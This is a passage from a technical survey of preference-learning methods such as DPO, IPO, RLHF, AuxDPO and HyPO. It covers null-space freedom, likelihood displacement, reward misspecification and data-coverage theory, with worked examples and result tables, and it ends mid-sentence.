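Raising the probability of a response that appears in no comparison does not affect the loss, because that response's column in $Q$ contains only zeros. Lowering the log-probabilities of all the recorded responses to a prompt by the same amount also leaves the loss unchanged, because the gaps between them stay the same. Since probabilities must sum to one, the probability that recorded responses lose goes to unrecorded ones. Rafailov and colleagues adapt a proposition from Hejna and colleagues, which states that infinitely many policies can share the minimum loss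 while giving probability to responses outside the data.

Their example has one prompt and three responses. The data contain two comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and each wins once. Neither comparison includes $y_3$, so the data give no evidence of whether it is a good response. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. Both $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.001, 0.001, 0.998)$ satisfy this. The loss is undefined at exactly $(0, 0, 1)$, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to that point without increasing the loss.

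The proposition requires that some null-space direction involve only recorded responses. This condition always holds, because the uniform lowering described above is such a direction. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as the harder condition to meet and use the conflicting preferences to meet it, but the conflict matters because it gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite gap. If $y_1$ had won both comparisons, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

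The same freedom exists at every point in training, not only at the minimum. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose the policy has multiplied the preferred response's probability by 1.5 and the rejected response's by 0.5. The difference of log-ratios is $\log 3$, and the loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \log 3)$, about 0.640. Multiplying the two probabilities by 0.15 and 0.05 instead gives the same difference and the same loss. If the reference policy gave each response a probability of 0.2, the first policy gives them 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves 0.6 for all other responses, the same as under the reference policy. The second gives them 0.03 and 0.01, which leaves 0.96 for responses outside the pair. Switching to IPO or SLiC does not help, since both losses depend on the same difference. IPO sets a target for that difference, but not for the probabilities of the two responses.

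In two-stage RLHF, the comparisons do not determine the reward of $y_3$ either. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, a reward model that overrated $y_3$ by only 0.69 would make $(0.001, 0.001, 0.998)$ the optimal policy. But that error does harm only if the policy later exploits it, whereas in DPO the comparisons leave the policy undetermined.

The argument shows that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. It assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted freely, whereas a neural network's parameters are shared across responses, so an update on one response changes the probabilities of many others. Training also starts at the reference policy, and we need experiments to find out where it goes from there.

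### A tree with one comparison

Rafailov and colleagues built a miniature version of text generation in which they could track every possible response. The model makes three choices in a row, each from the same three actions, so there are 27 possible sequences. They used a small recurrent neural network as the policy, fine-tuned it on three demonstrations, and trained it on a single comparison between two of those demonstrations. They repeated this with DPO, IPO and SLiC at $\beta = 0.01$, $0.1$ and $0.5$.

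All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, usually concentrating it on a few of them. The probability of the sequences in the comparison often fell, sometimes even for the preferred one. The pattern was similar across values of $\beta$, so a stronger penalty did not remove it.

The DPO results also varied between runs with the same settings. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in one run kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence, while the policies in three other runs distributed it differently. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss has many solutions and that chance affects which one training finds. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data. It shows that a shared-parameter network can drift in the way the null-space argument allows, but it does not estimate how far a language model would drift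 with 92,000 comparisons.

### Where the lost probability goes

The summarisation runs showed that summaries can improve even when preferred responses become somewhat less probable. Whether this drop does harm depends on which responses become more probable instead. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop likelihood displacement. They distinguish benign cases, in which the probability goes to equally good responses, from catastrophic ones, in which it goes to much worse responses.

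Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment in which none of these could be the cause. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

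| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
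| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, much of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The effect also appeared without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO instead of DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model can represent one preference between two tokens, so limited capacity does not explain these results.

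The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. Its last layer represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each token $z$ as a vector $W_z$, and the token's score before normalisation is $W_z \cdot h$. The normalising constant cancels when we compare two tokens, so

$$\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l) = (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) \cdot h.$$

Changing $h$ widens this gap fastest when $h$ moves in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Every other token then gains or loses according to how well its vector aligns with that difference. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards something unrelated to either.

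For example, suppose "No" has the vector $(-1, 1)$, "Never" $(-2, 1)$ and "Yes" $(1, 1)$, so that the first coordinate runs from strong denial to agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1, 0)$, which points towards agreement. The model starts with probabilities of 90% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". Moving $h$ three units in the direction of the difference makes "No" about 360 times as probable as "Never", up from 18 times, as the loss requires. But the probability of "No" falls to 4%, while that of "Yes" rises to 96%.

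For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's hidden states. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

and a high value means that the model represents the two responses in a similar way. To test it, they ranked the comparisons in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

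In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to encourage refusals made models refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already refused many unsafe requests and had them generate two responses to each unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and another model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on the pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The pairs resemble "No over Never" because the preferred and rejected responses mean nearly the same thing, and much of the probability shifted to responses that comply with the request.

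Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. The loss function and the number of parameters were unchanged, so the harm depended on which comparisons the data contained and how the model represented them. Overparameterisation makes displacement possible, and the learned representation determines which responses gain the probability.

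### When the policy cannot represent the true reward

Misspecification can cause failures even with unlimited data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider a policy with $d$ parameters over $m$ prompt-response pairs, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Each setting of the parameters gives one implicit reward function. These functions form a $d$-dimensional surface in an $m$-dimensional space, and the true reward $r^*$ will usually lie off the surface.

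They show that DPO then chooses the point on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare that pair, $p_{r^*}$ is the true preference probability and $p_r$ is the one implied by the reward $r$. If $r^*$ lies on the surface, a perfect fit is possible and the counts do not affect the answer. If it lies off the surface, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the pairs that appear most often have the most influence on the compromise.

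Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and chooses uniformly. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $a$, $-a$ and 0, with $a = \beta\theta$. This policy can raise the first response or the second, but it cannot raise both above the third. Each pair on its own would favour a different value of $a$:

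| Pair | True chance | Chance the policy implies | Best $a$ for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beats third | 73% | $\sigma(a)$ | 1 |
| Second beats first | 73% | $\sigma(-2a)$ | −0.5 |
| Second beats third | 88% | $\sigma(-a)$ | −2 |

Comparisons between the first and third responses push $a$ up, and the others push it down. Suppose the data compare the first and third 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

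$$50\,\big[0.731 - \sigma(a)\big] = 10\,\big[0.731 - \sigma(-2a)\big] + 5\,\big[0.881 - \sigma(-a)\big],$$

where the 10 is twice 5 because the gap between the first two responses changes twice as fast as $a$. The solution is $a \approx 0.4$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, the solution is $a \approx -0.43$, the best response has a probability of 48%, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

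More data of the same kind would not help. The calculation already uses the exact preference probabilities, so multiplying all the counts by a thousand would not change the solution. Coverage is not the problem either, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. A smaller $\beta$ makes the learned policy more extreme, because the data determine $a$ and $\theta$ equals $a/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the second-best response 98% of the time if trained on the unbalanced data, and the best response 99% of the time if trained on the balanced data.

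Two-stage RLHF would avoid the reversal if its reward model could represent all three rewards. It would learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 regardless of the counts, and then look for the best available $\theta$. The reference policy is always one of the options and incurs no KL penalty, so the optimum cannot have a lower average reward than the reference.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, based on what RLHF would do near the reference policy. In the example, for large $\beta$, the best policy satisfies $\beta\theta \approx (r_1 - r_2)/2$. It depends only on the difference between the first two responses' rewards, and not on the third's. Many reward functions therefore lead to the same policy, and DPO needs to find only one of them.

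AuxDPO adds an auxiliary offset to each response's implicit reward and constrains the offsets to directions that would not change the RLHF policy. In this example, the first two responses share an offset $c$ and the third has its own offset $e$, so the fitted rewards are $a + c$, $-a + c$ and $e$. These match the true rewards exactly when $a = -0.5$, $c = 1.5$ and $e = 0$. Since every pair then fits perfectly, the counts no longer matter. In the paper's simulations, AuxDPO reached $\theta = -0.5$ with both the unbalanced and the balanced data, for an average reward of 1.20. This is the RLHF solution for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the exact RLHF optimum for this one-parameter policy is close to $\theta = -1$, with an average reward of about 1.42, so AuxDPO corrects the direction of the change but stops well short of that optimum.

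For language models, they gave each training response its own offset and compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. The clearest test used MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on general comparisons from UltraFeedback or on correct and incorrect answers to MMLU-Pro questions kept separate from the test, then measured how often it answered the test questions correctly.

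| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro answers |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

They also report gains in ranking accuracy on smaller models, but ranking accuracy was a poor guide to quality in the summarisation runs, so the generated answers are better evidence.

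AuxDPO clearly did best here, but it is less clear that correcting misspecification was the reason. The constraint on the offsets involves one gradient vector per response, with as many entries as the model has trainable parameters. For the few responses in a training batch, these vectors will almost always be linearly independent in an eight-billion-dimensional space, and then only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. The implementation for large models therefore enforces the constraint softly and adds a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. These offsets may also act as a regulariser, because they let the loss on a pair fall without changing the policy. DPOP, which has no such offsets, also beat DPO in both columns.

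In another experiment, which tested capacity more directly, they used the same model throughout and varied the share of its layers that training could change, from a quarter to all of them, with more restricted settings in some tests. Ranking accuracy generally rose with the trainable share, but only slightly beyond three quarters. AuxDPO had a marked advantage over DPO in the most restricted settings, as we would expect if misspecification was part of the problem.

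### Which model is the bottleneck

In two-stage RLHF, the reward model may also be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO and RLHF under every combination of these limits. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so that only the limits of the models matter, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

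| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO makes the compromise that Gopalan and colleagues describe. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, an error DPO avoids because it has no separate reward model. If the policy and reward model are both limited but can represent the same reward functions, up to a constant for each prompt, the two methods produce equally good policies. If one model can represent more than the other, either method can produce the better policy, so RLHF can do worse than DPO even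 when its reward model is the more expressive one.

Shi and colleagues also argue that the policy is more likely to be the limited one, because it has a harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so at each step it must account for how the response is likely to continue. Consider a two-token response whose reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference policy follows the first token "a" with a good token 90% of the time, and the first token "b" with one only 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy must raise the odds of "a" over "b" by a factor of

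$$\frac{0.9e + 0.1}{0.1e + 0.9} \approx 2.2,$$

even though the first token has no effect on the reward. The reward model needs to recognise good second tokens, but the policy also needs to know what the reference policy tends to write after each first token.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. A published model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. DPO also did better when both were limited, which the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiments used an online form of DPO and only three random seeds, and the unrestricted reward model was the true reward itself.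 The results support the direction of the theory but do not show how often each case arises in practice.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the theory may help reconcile larger studies that disagree. In the original DPO experiments, DPO beat PPO, but the reward model was a briefly trained network based on GPT-2 Large. Later studies with stronger reward models found that PPO did better. These studies differ in many other respects, so reward model quality is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

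### What capacity can and cannot explain

The smallest Pythia model, with 1B parameters, degraded soonest. If overoptimization came simply from having too many parameters, the larger models should have suffered more. The null-space argument does not predict this result, but it does not conflict with it either. All three Pythia models had thousands of parameters per comparison, so the comparisons left almost everything undetermined at every size. The 1B model must have done worst because of something that differed between the models.

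Besides having more parameters, a larger model of the same family has usually learned better representations in pre-training. The work on likelihood displacement indicates that these representations affect which responses gain probability when the preference data don't determine this. A model that represents a clumsy summary and a good one in nearly the same way may raise the probability of both when it should raise only that of the good one. This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models fall back on simple features such as length.

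The larger model may also be able to represent a policy closer to the optimum. If so, misspecification could explain some of the 1B model's poor results, but it does not by itself explain why quality would first rise and then fall. It describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited data. On the way there, a policy might improve before getting worse, or decline from the start as in the three-response example.

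The Pythia runs varied all three together. Freezing layers separates them better because it limits what training can change without altering the pre-trained model. The results with frozen layers suggest that too little trainable capacity harms DPO, but they compare only final scores and do not track quality against KL divergence, so we do not know whether freezing makes the decline start earlier. Overoptimization does not require a large model, since Huang and colleagues construct a case with only two candidate reward functions. Adding parameters can reduce the error from misspecification, but it does not provide information about responses missing from the comparisons.

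## How much of the response space the data must cover

Any guarantee for a method that learns from fixed comparisons must assume that the data cover some set of responses. In the theorems of *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), DPO needs data that cover every possible response, whereas two-stage RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference policy. Both methods learn from the same labels, so the difference must come from how they use those labels.

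### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty,

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the true reward $r^*$ lies between $-R$ and $R$.

Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if

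$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $x$ ranges over the prompts that can occur. For any response $y$, one of these policies always gives $y$. The condition therefore amounts to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \ge 1/C_{\text{glo}}$ for every response, however absurd.

Local coverage asks for less. For each KL budget $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$, there must be a constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ such that

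$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}} \quad \text{for every policy with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{kl}}.$$

Both conditions use the largest probability ratio, whereas the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ averages the ratio over the policy's own responses.

Local coverage always holds with some finite constant, because a policy with finite KL divergence cannot produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy, and the number of possible responses is finite. But the constant can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a policy gives some response 1% of the time, the reference policy gives it $e^{50}$ (about $5\times10^{21}$) times less often, and the two otherwise agree. Their KL divergence is only about 0.49. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the constant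 is reasonably small.

### The counterexamples for DPO and IPO

To show that DPO can fail without global coverage, Song and colleagues first grant it a generous assumption. They suppose that its implicit reward $\hat r$, including the prompt-dependent term $\beta\log Z(x)$, is accurate on the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

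Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO could not learn this much from any amount of data. The construction has five steps, illustrated with numbers for $\beta = 0.1$.

1. There is one prompt with three responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$, so global coverage fails.
2. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy, so it never gives $y_3$ either. If the true reward of $y_1$ exceeds that of $y_2$ by 0.11, the optimal probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
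3. Let the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ both be too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The reference policy writes only these two responses, so the mean squared error is exactly $\varepsilon$, as the assumption permits.
4. Lowering an implicit reward by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ multiplies the response's probability by $e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$. For an error of 0.01, the factor is 0.905, and the two probabilities fall to 0.68 and 0.23.
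5. The remaining 0.095 goes to $y_3$. Its probability under the reference policy is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J_\beta = -\infty$.

An error of 0.1 would put 63% of the probability on $y_3$. The gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is exactly right throughout, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. Rafailov and colleagues found this freedom in the null space of the comparisons. Earlier counterexamples needed either unanimous preferences or large errors in the reward, but in this one people disagree as Bradley-Terry predicts and the reward errors on recorded responses are tiny.

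The argument requires the set of candidate policies to include this one, and it shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty, since the average true reward cannot fall below $-R$. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros do not normally occur.

Song and colleagues use a second construction to show that the KL divergence in the opposite direction can also be arbitrarily large. It works even when every response has positive probability, which makes it the more worrying case for real models. Suppose the reference policy produces some response once in 10,000 times, and DPO's implicit reward for it is too high by 10. The mean squared error is $10^{-4}\times 10^2 = 0.01$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the overestimate multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{100}$, so if the true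 rewards are of ordinary size, the trained policy produces almost nothing else.

The IPO counterexample assumes even more favourable conditions, with unlimited data and training that finds an exact minimiser of the loss. With the same three responses, minimising the loss still fixes only the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$, so $y_3$ can take any share of the probability below one. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods of this kind fail for the same reason.

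### Why RLHF needs only local coverage

The positive result for RLHF rests on one extra assumption: the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimal policy for a reward model $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\Big) \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

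The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. RLHF's policy therefore stays within a known KL divergence of the reference policy, and the data only needs to cover the policies in that region.

The two guarantees then have the same form:

| Method | Condition | Shortfall in $J_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Global coverage | $O(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ |
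| RLHF with a bounded reward model | Local coverage with $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}} = 2R'/\beta$ | $O(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ |

The proofs are also nearly the same. Each method returns the best policy for its own estimated reward, so any shortfall comes from errors in that reward. The shortfall is at most the average difference between the error on a response from the optimal policy and the error on a response from the trained one. The mean square of this difference is at most $C^2$ times what it would be if both responses came from the reference policy. With $n$ comparisons, the mean square under the reference policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the number of comparisons that suffices grows as $C^2$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable if all the responses come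 from the starting policy. Any offline method then needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to a coverage coefficient.

The two methods therefore differ because RLHF's reward model is assumed to be bounded. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give $y_3$ an infinite reward. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's outputs, while there is no equally natural way to bound DPO's implicit reward, which is a logarithm of a probability ratio.

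Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that without this asymmetry, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies whatever the coverage. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and that optimisation is exact. With a reference policy, it also assumes that the unrestricted DPO solution lies within the policy class. Their experiments on TL;DR with Pythia models give evidence that better regularisation alone does not explain why online methods do better in practice, so coverage is at most part of the explanation.

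Bounded rewards do not make RLHF safe either. Suppose the reference policy writes a bad response once in 10,000 times, and that this response has a true reward of $-1$ while every other response has a reward of 0. A reward model that gives the bad response $+1$ and is otherwise perfect has a mean squared error of only 0.0004. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for this reward model gives the bad response 69% of the time. This is consistent with the local guarantee, because the bad response is about 6,900 times as likely under this policy as under the reference policy, and $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ must be at least that large. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee, because the KL penalty is too weak to induce enough pessimism. The claim that KL regularisation is too weak is compatible with their result, because the regularisation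 keeps the KL divergence finite but does not keep the probability ratios small.

### Fresh samples without new labels

In the setting of Song and colleagues, online methods use fresh samples to measure the policy's drift. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, instead attributes the separation to exploration, because methods that generate their own data can discover good responses that the data set lacks. That explanation does not fit this setting, where nobody labels the new responses and the reward model learns only from the original comparisons.

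In the DPO counterexample, suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-20}$ instead of zero. Under the trained policy, the recorded responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have log-ratios of about 0.3 and −0.8. Their difference, and therefore the DPO loss, is the same as under the optimal policy. But about one in ten responses sampled from the trained policy is $y_3$, which has a log-ratio of about 44. Averaging the log-ratios over the samples gives a KL divergence of about 4.2, nearly all of it from $y_3$. One can see from the two models' probabilities alone, without judging whether $y_3$ is a good response, that the policy has moved to responses the comparisons give no information about.

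Song and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). In principle, one could restrict DPO to policies with a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$, and they prove that this version needs only local coverage. Since $R'$ is unknown in practice, HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty of adjustable strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

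At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs. It then samples responses to prompts from the data set using the current policy, and estimates the gradient of the penalty from them:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

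The log-ratio acts as a fixed weight, so a sampled response loses more probability the further its log-ratio exceeds the average. The experiments used two sampled responses per prompt, with each one's log-ratio as the baseline for the other, which reduces noise. A single update combines both gradients.

HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but it generates text during training, which is slow. On four GPUs, the summarisation runs took 1 to 2 hours with DPO and 4 to 5 with HyPO. On a larger chat task, one epoch took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO.

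Two later methods have confusingly similar names. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) combines offline comparisons with newly labelled ones, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the name HyPO for a modified DPO loss.

### What HyPO achieved

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR dataset for one epoch with three random seeds. They used GPT-4 to judge 600 summaries against the human-written references.

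| Model | Method | Win rate (standard deviation) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

Models trained with HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and wrote better summaries than models trained with DPO. The improvement is clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is only about twice its standard error. When the researchers trained the 2.8B model for five epochs, the KL divergence also grew less under HyPO than under DPO.

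Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$, and the reported results do not include DPO at other values. A larger $\beta$ would also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy, so some of the gain may come from a stronger overall penalty rather than from applying it to fresh samples. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would separate these two effects.

On the chat task, the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained on UltraFeedback with either DPO or HyPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale, the score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also penalized length in this experiment, so these results are weaker evidence that its KL term helps.

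Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rate on summarisation is still below published results for PPO. They take this as a sign that their theory does not explain all of online RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### How large the coefficients are for text

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small per-token differences compound. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.02 times as probable as the reference policy does, the whole response is $1.02^{200} \approx 52$ times as probable. A per-token ratio of 1.05 gives about 17,000. With 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.02 gives about 400 million. Under a bound that grows as $C^2$, even the factor of 52 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 2,700.

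The global constant is far larger. If the reference policy gives each token of an ordinary 50-token summary a probability of one half, the summary has a probability of $2^{-50}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{15}$, and less likely strings raise this lower bound further.

We can also work out a minimum coverage coefficient for the policies that Song and colleagues trained. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so

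$$C^\pi \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The smallest KL divergence in the table, 27.1, implies a coefficient $C$ of at least $6\times10^{11}$. With about 93,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{C/n}$ is then over 2,000, too large for the bound to guarantee anything, yet this policy produced better summaries than DPO's. The theory can explain why controlling drift helps, but it cannot predict how many comparisons a real model needs.

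### Estimating coverage

When the reference policy generated the pairs, a developer can compute the probability ratio for any sampled response. But rare responses dominate the average ratio, so a low estimate may be wrong. For the policy that gives one response 1% of the time at a ratio of $e^{50}$, a sample of 50 responses will not include that response 60% of the time, and the estimated coefficient will then be about 1 instead of $5\times10^{19}$.

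Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the largest ratio with the average one. For a fixed policy, they bound the effect of reward-model errors on the objective by $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times the root mean squared error on the training distribution. They also split the coefficient $C^\pi$ into one factor for a mismatch in prompts and one for a mismatch in responses, which could help a developer decide what data to collect, but they do not measure the coefficient. They also analyse estimates of the KL divergence, which are noisy because a few samples have extreme log-ratios. Clipping those log-ratios reduces the noise but introduces a bias that more samples cannot remove.

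Ratios for individual tokens are easier to monitor, but they can be misleading. If a policy raises the probability of an unusual first token from one in a million to one half and then continues exactly as the reference policy would, every later token has a ratio of 1, but the whole response has a ratio of 500,000. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), which studies a reinforcement learning algorithm, proves a similar result for the opposite mismatch, where the data contain openings that the current policy rarely writes.

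If other models wrote the responses, their probabilities are usually unavailable. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that coverage is then impossible to estimate directly in general. They study a more forgiving quantity, the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The profile at $N$ is the share of $\pi$'s responses that are at least $N$ times less probable under the model $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi$. It measures how often coverage fails but not by how much, so in the example with the ratio of $e^{50}$, the profile at $N = 100$ is just 1%.

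Chen and colleagues also propose a way to choose among several checkpoints without knowing the data source's probabilities. A developer compares each checkpoint with every other one and finds the share of held-out examples to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The developer then chooses the checkpoint whose largest share is smallest. This ranks the checkpoints but does not give the coefficient that the theorems need.

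### Coverage of similar responses

Probability ratios ignore similarities between responses, which makes coverage look worse than it is. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features each, $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, of which only the first two appear in the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a method that learns rewards of 1 and 5.5 for the first two can infer a reward of 10 for the third. (The weights printed in the paper are reversed, which would make the unseen response the worst.) DPO can then correctly raise the probability of the third response, even though it appears in no comparison, while lowering the probability of the other two.

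For linear features, the theory replaces the probability ratio with

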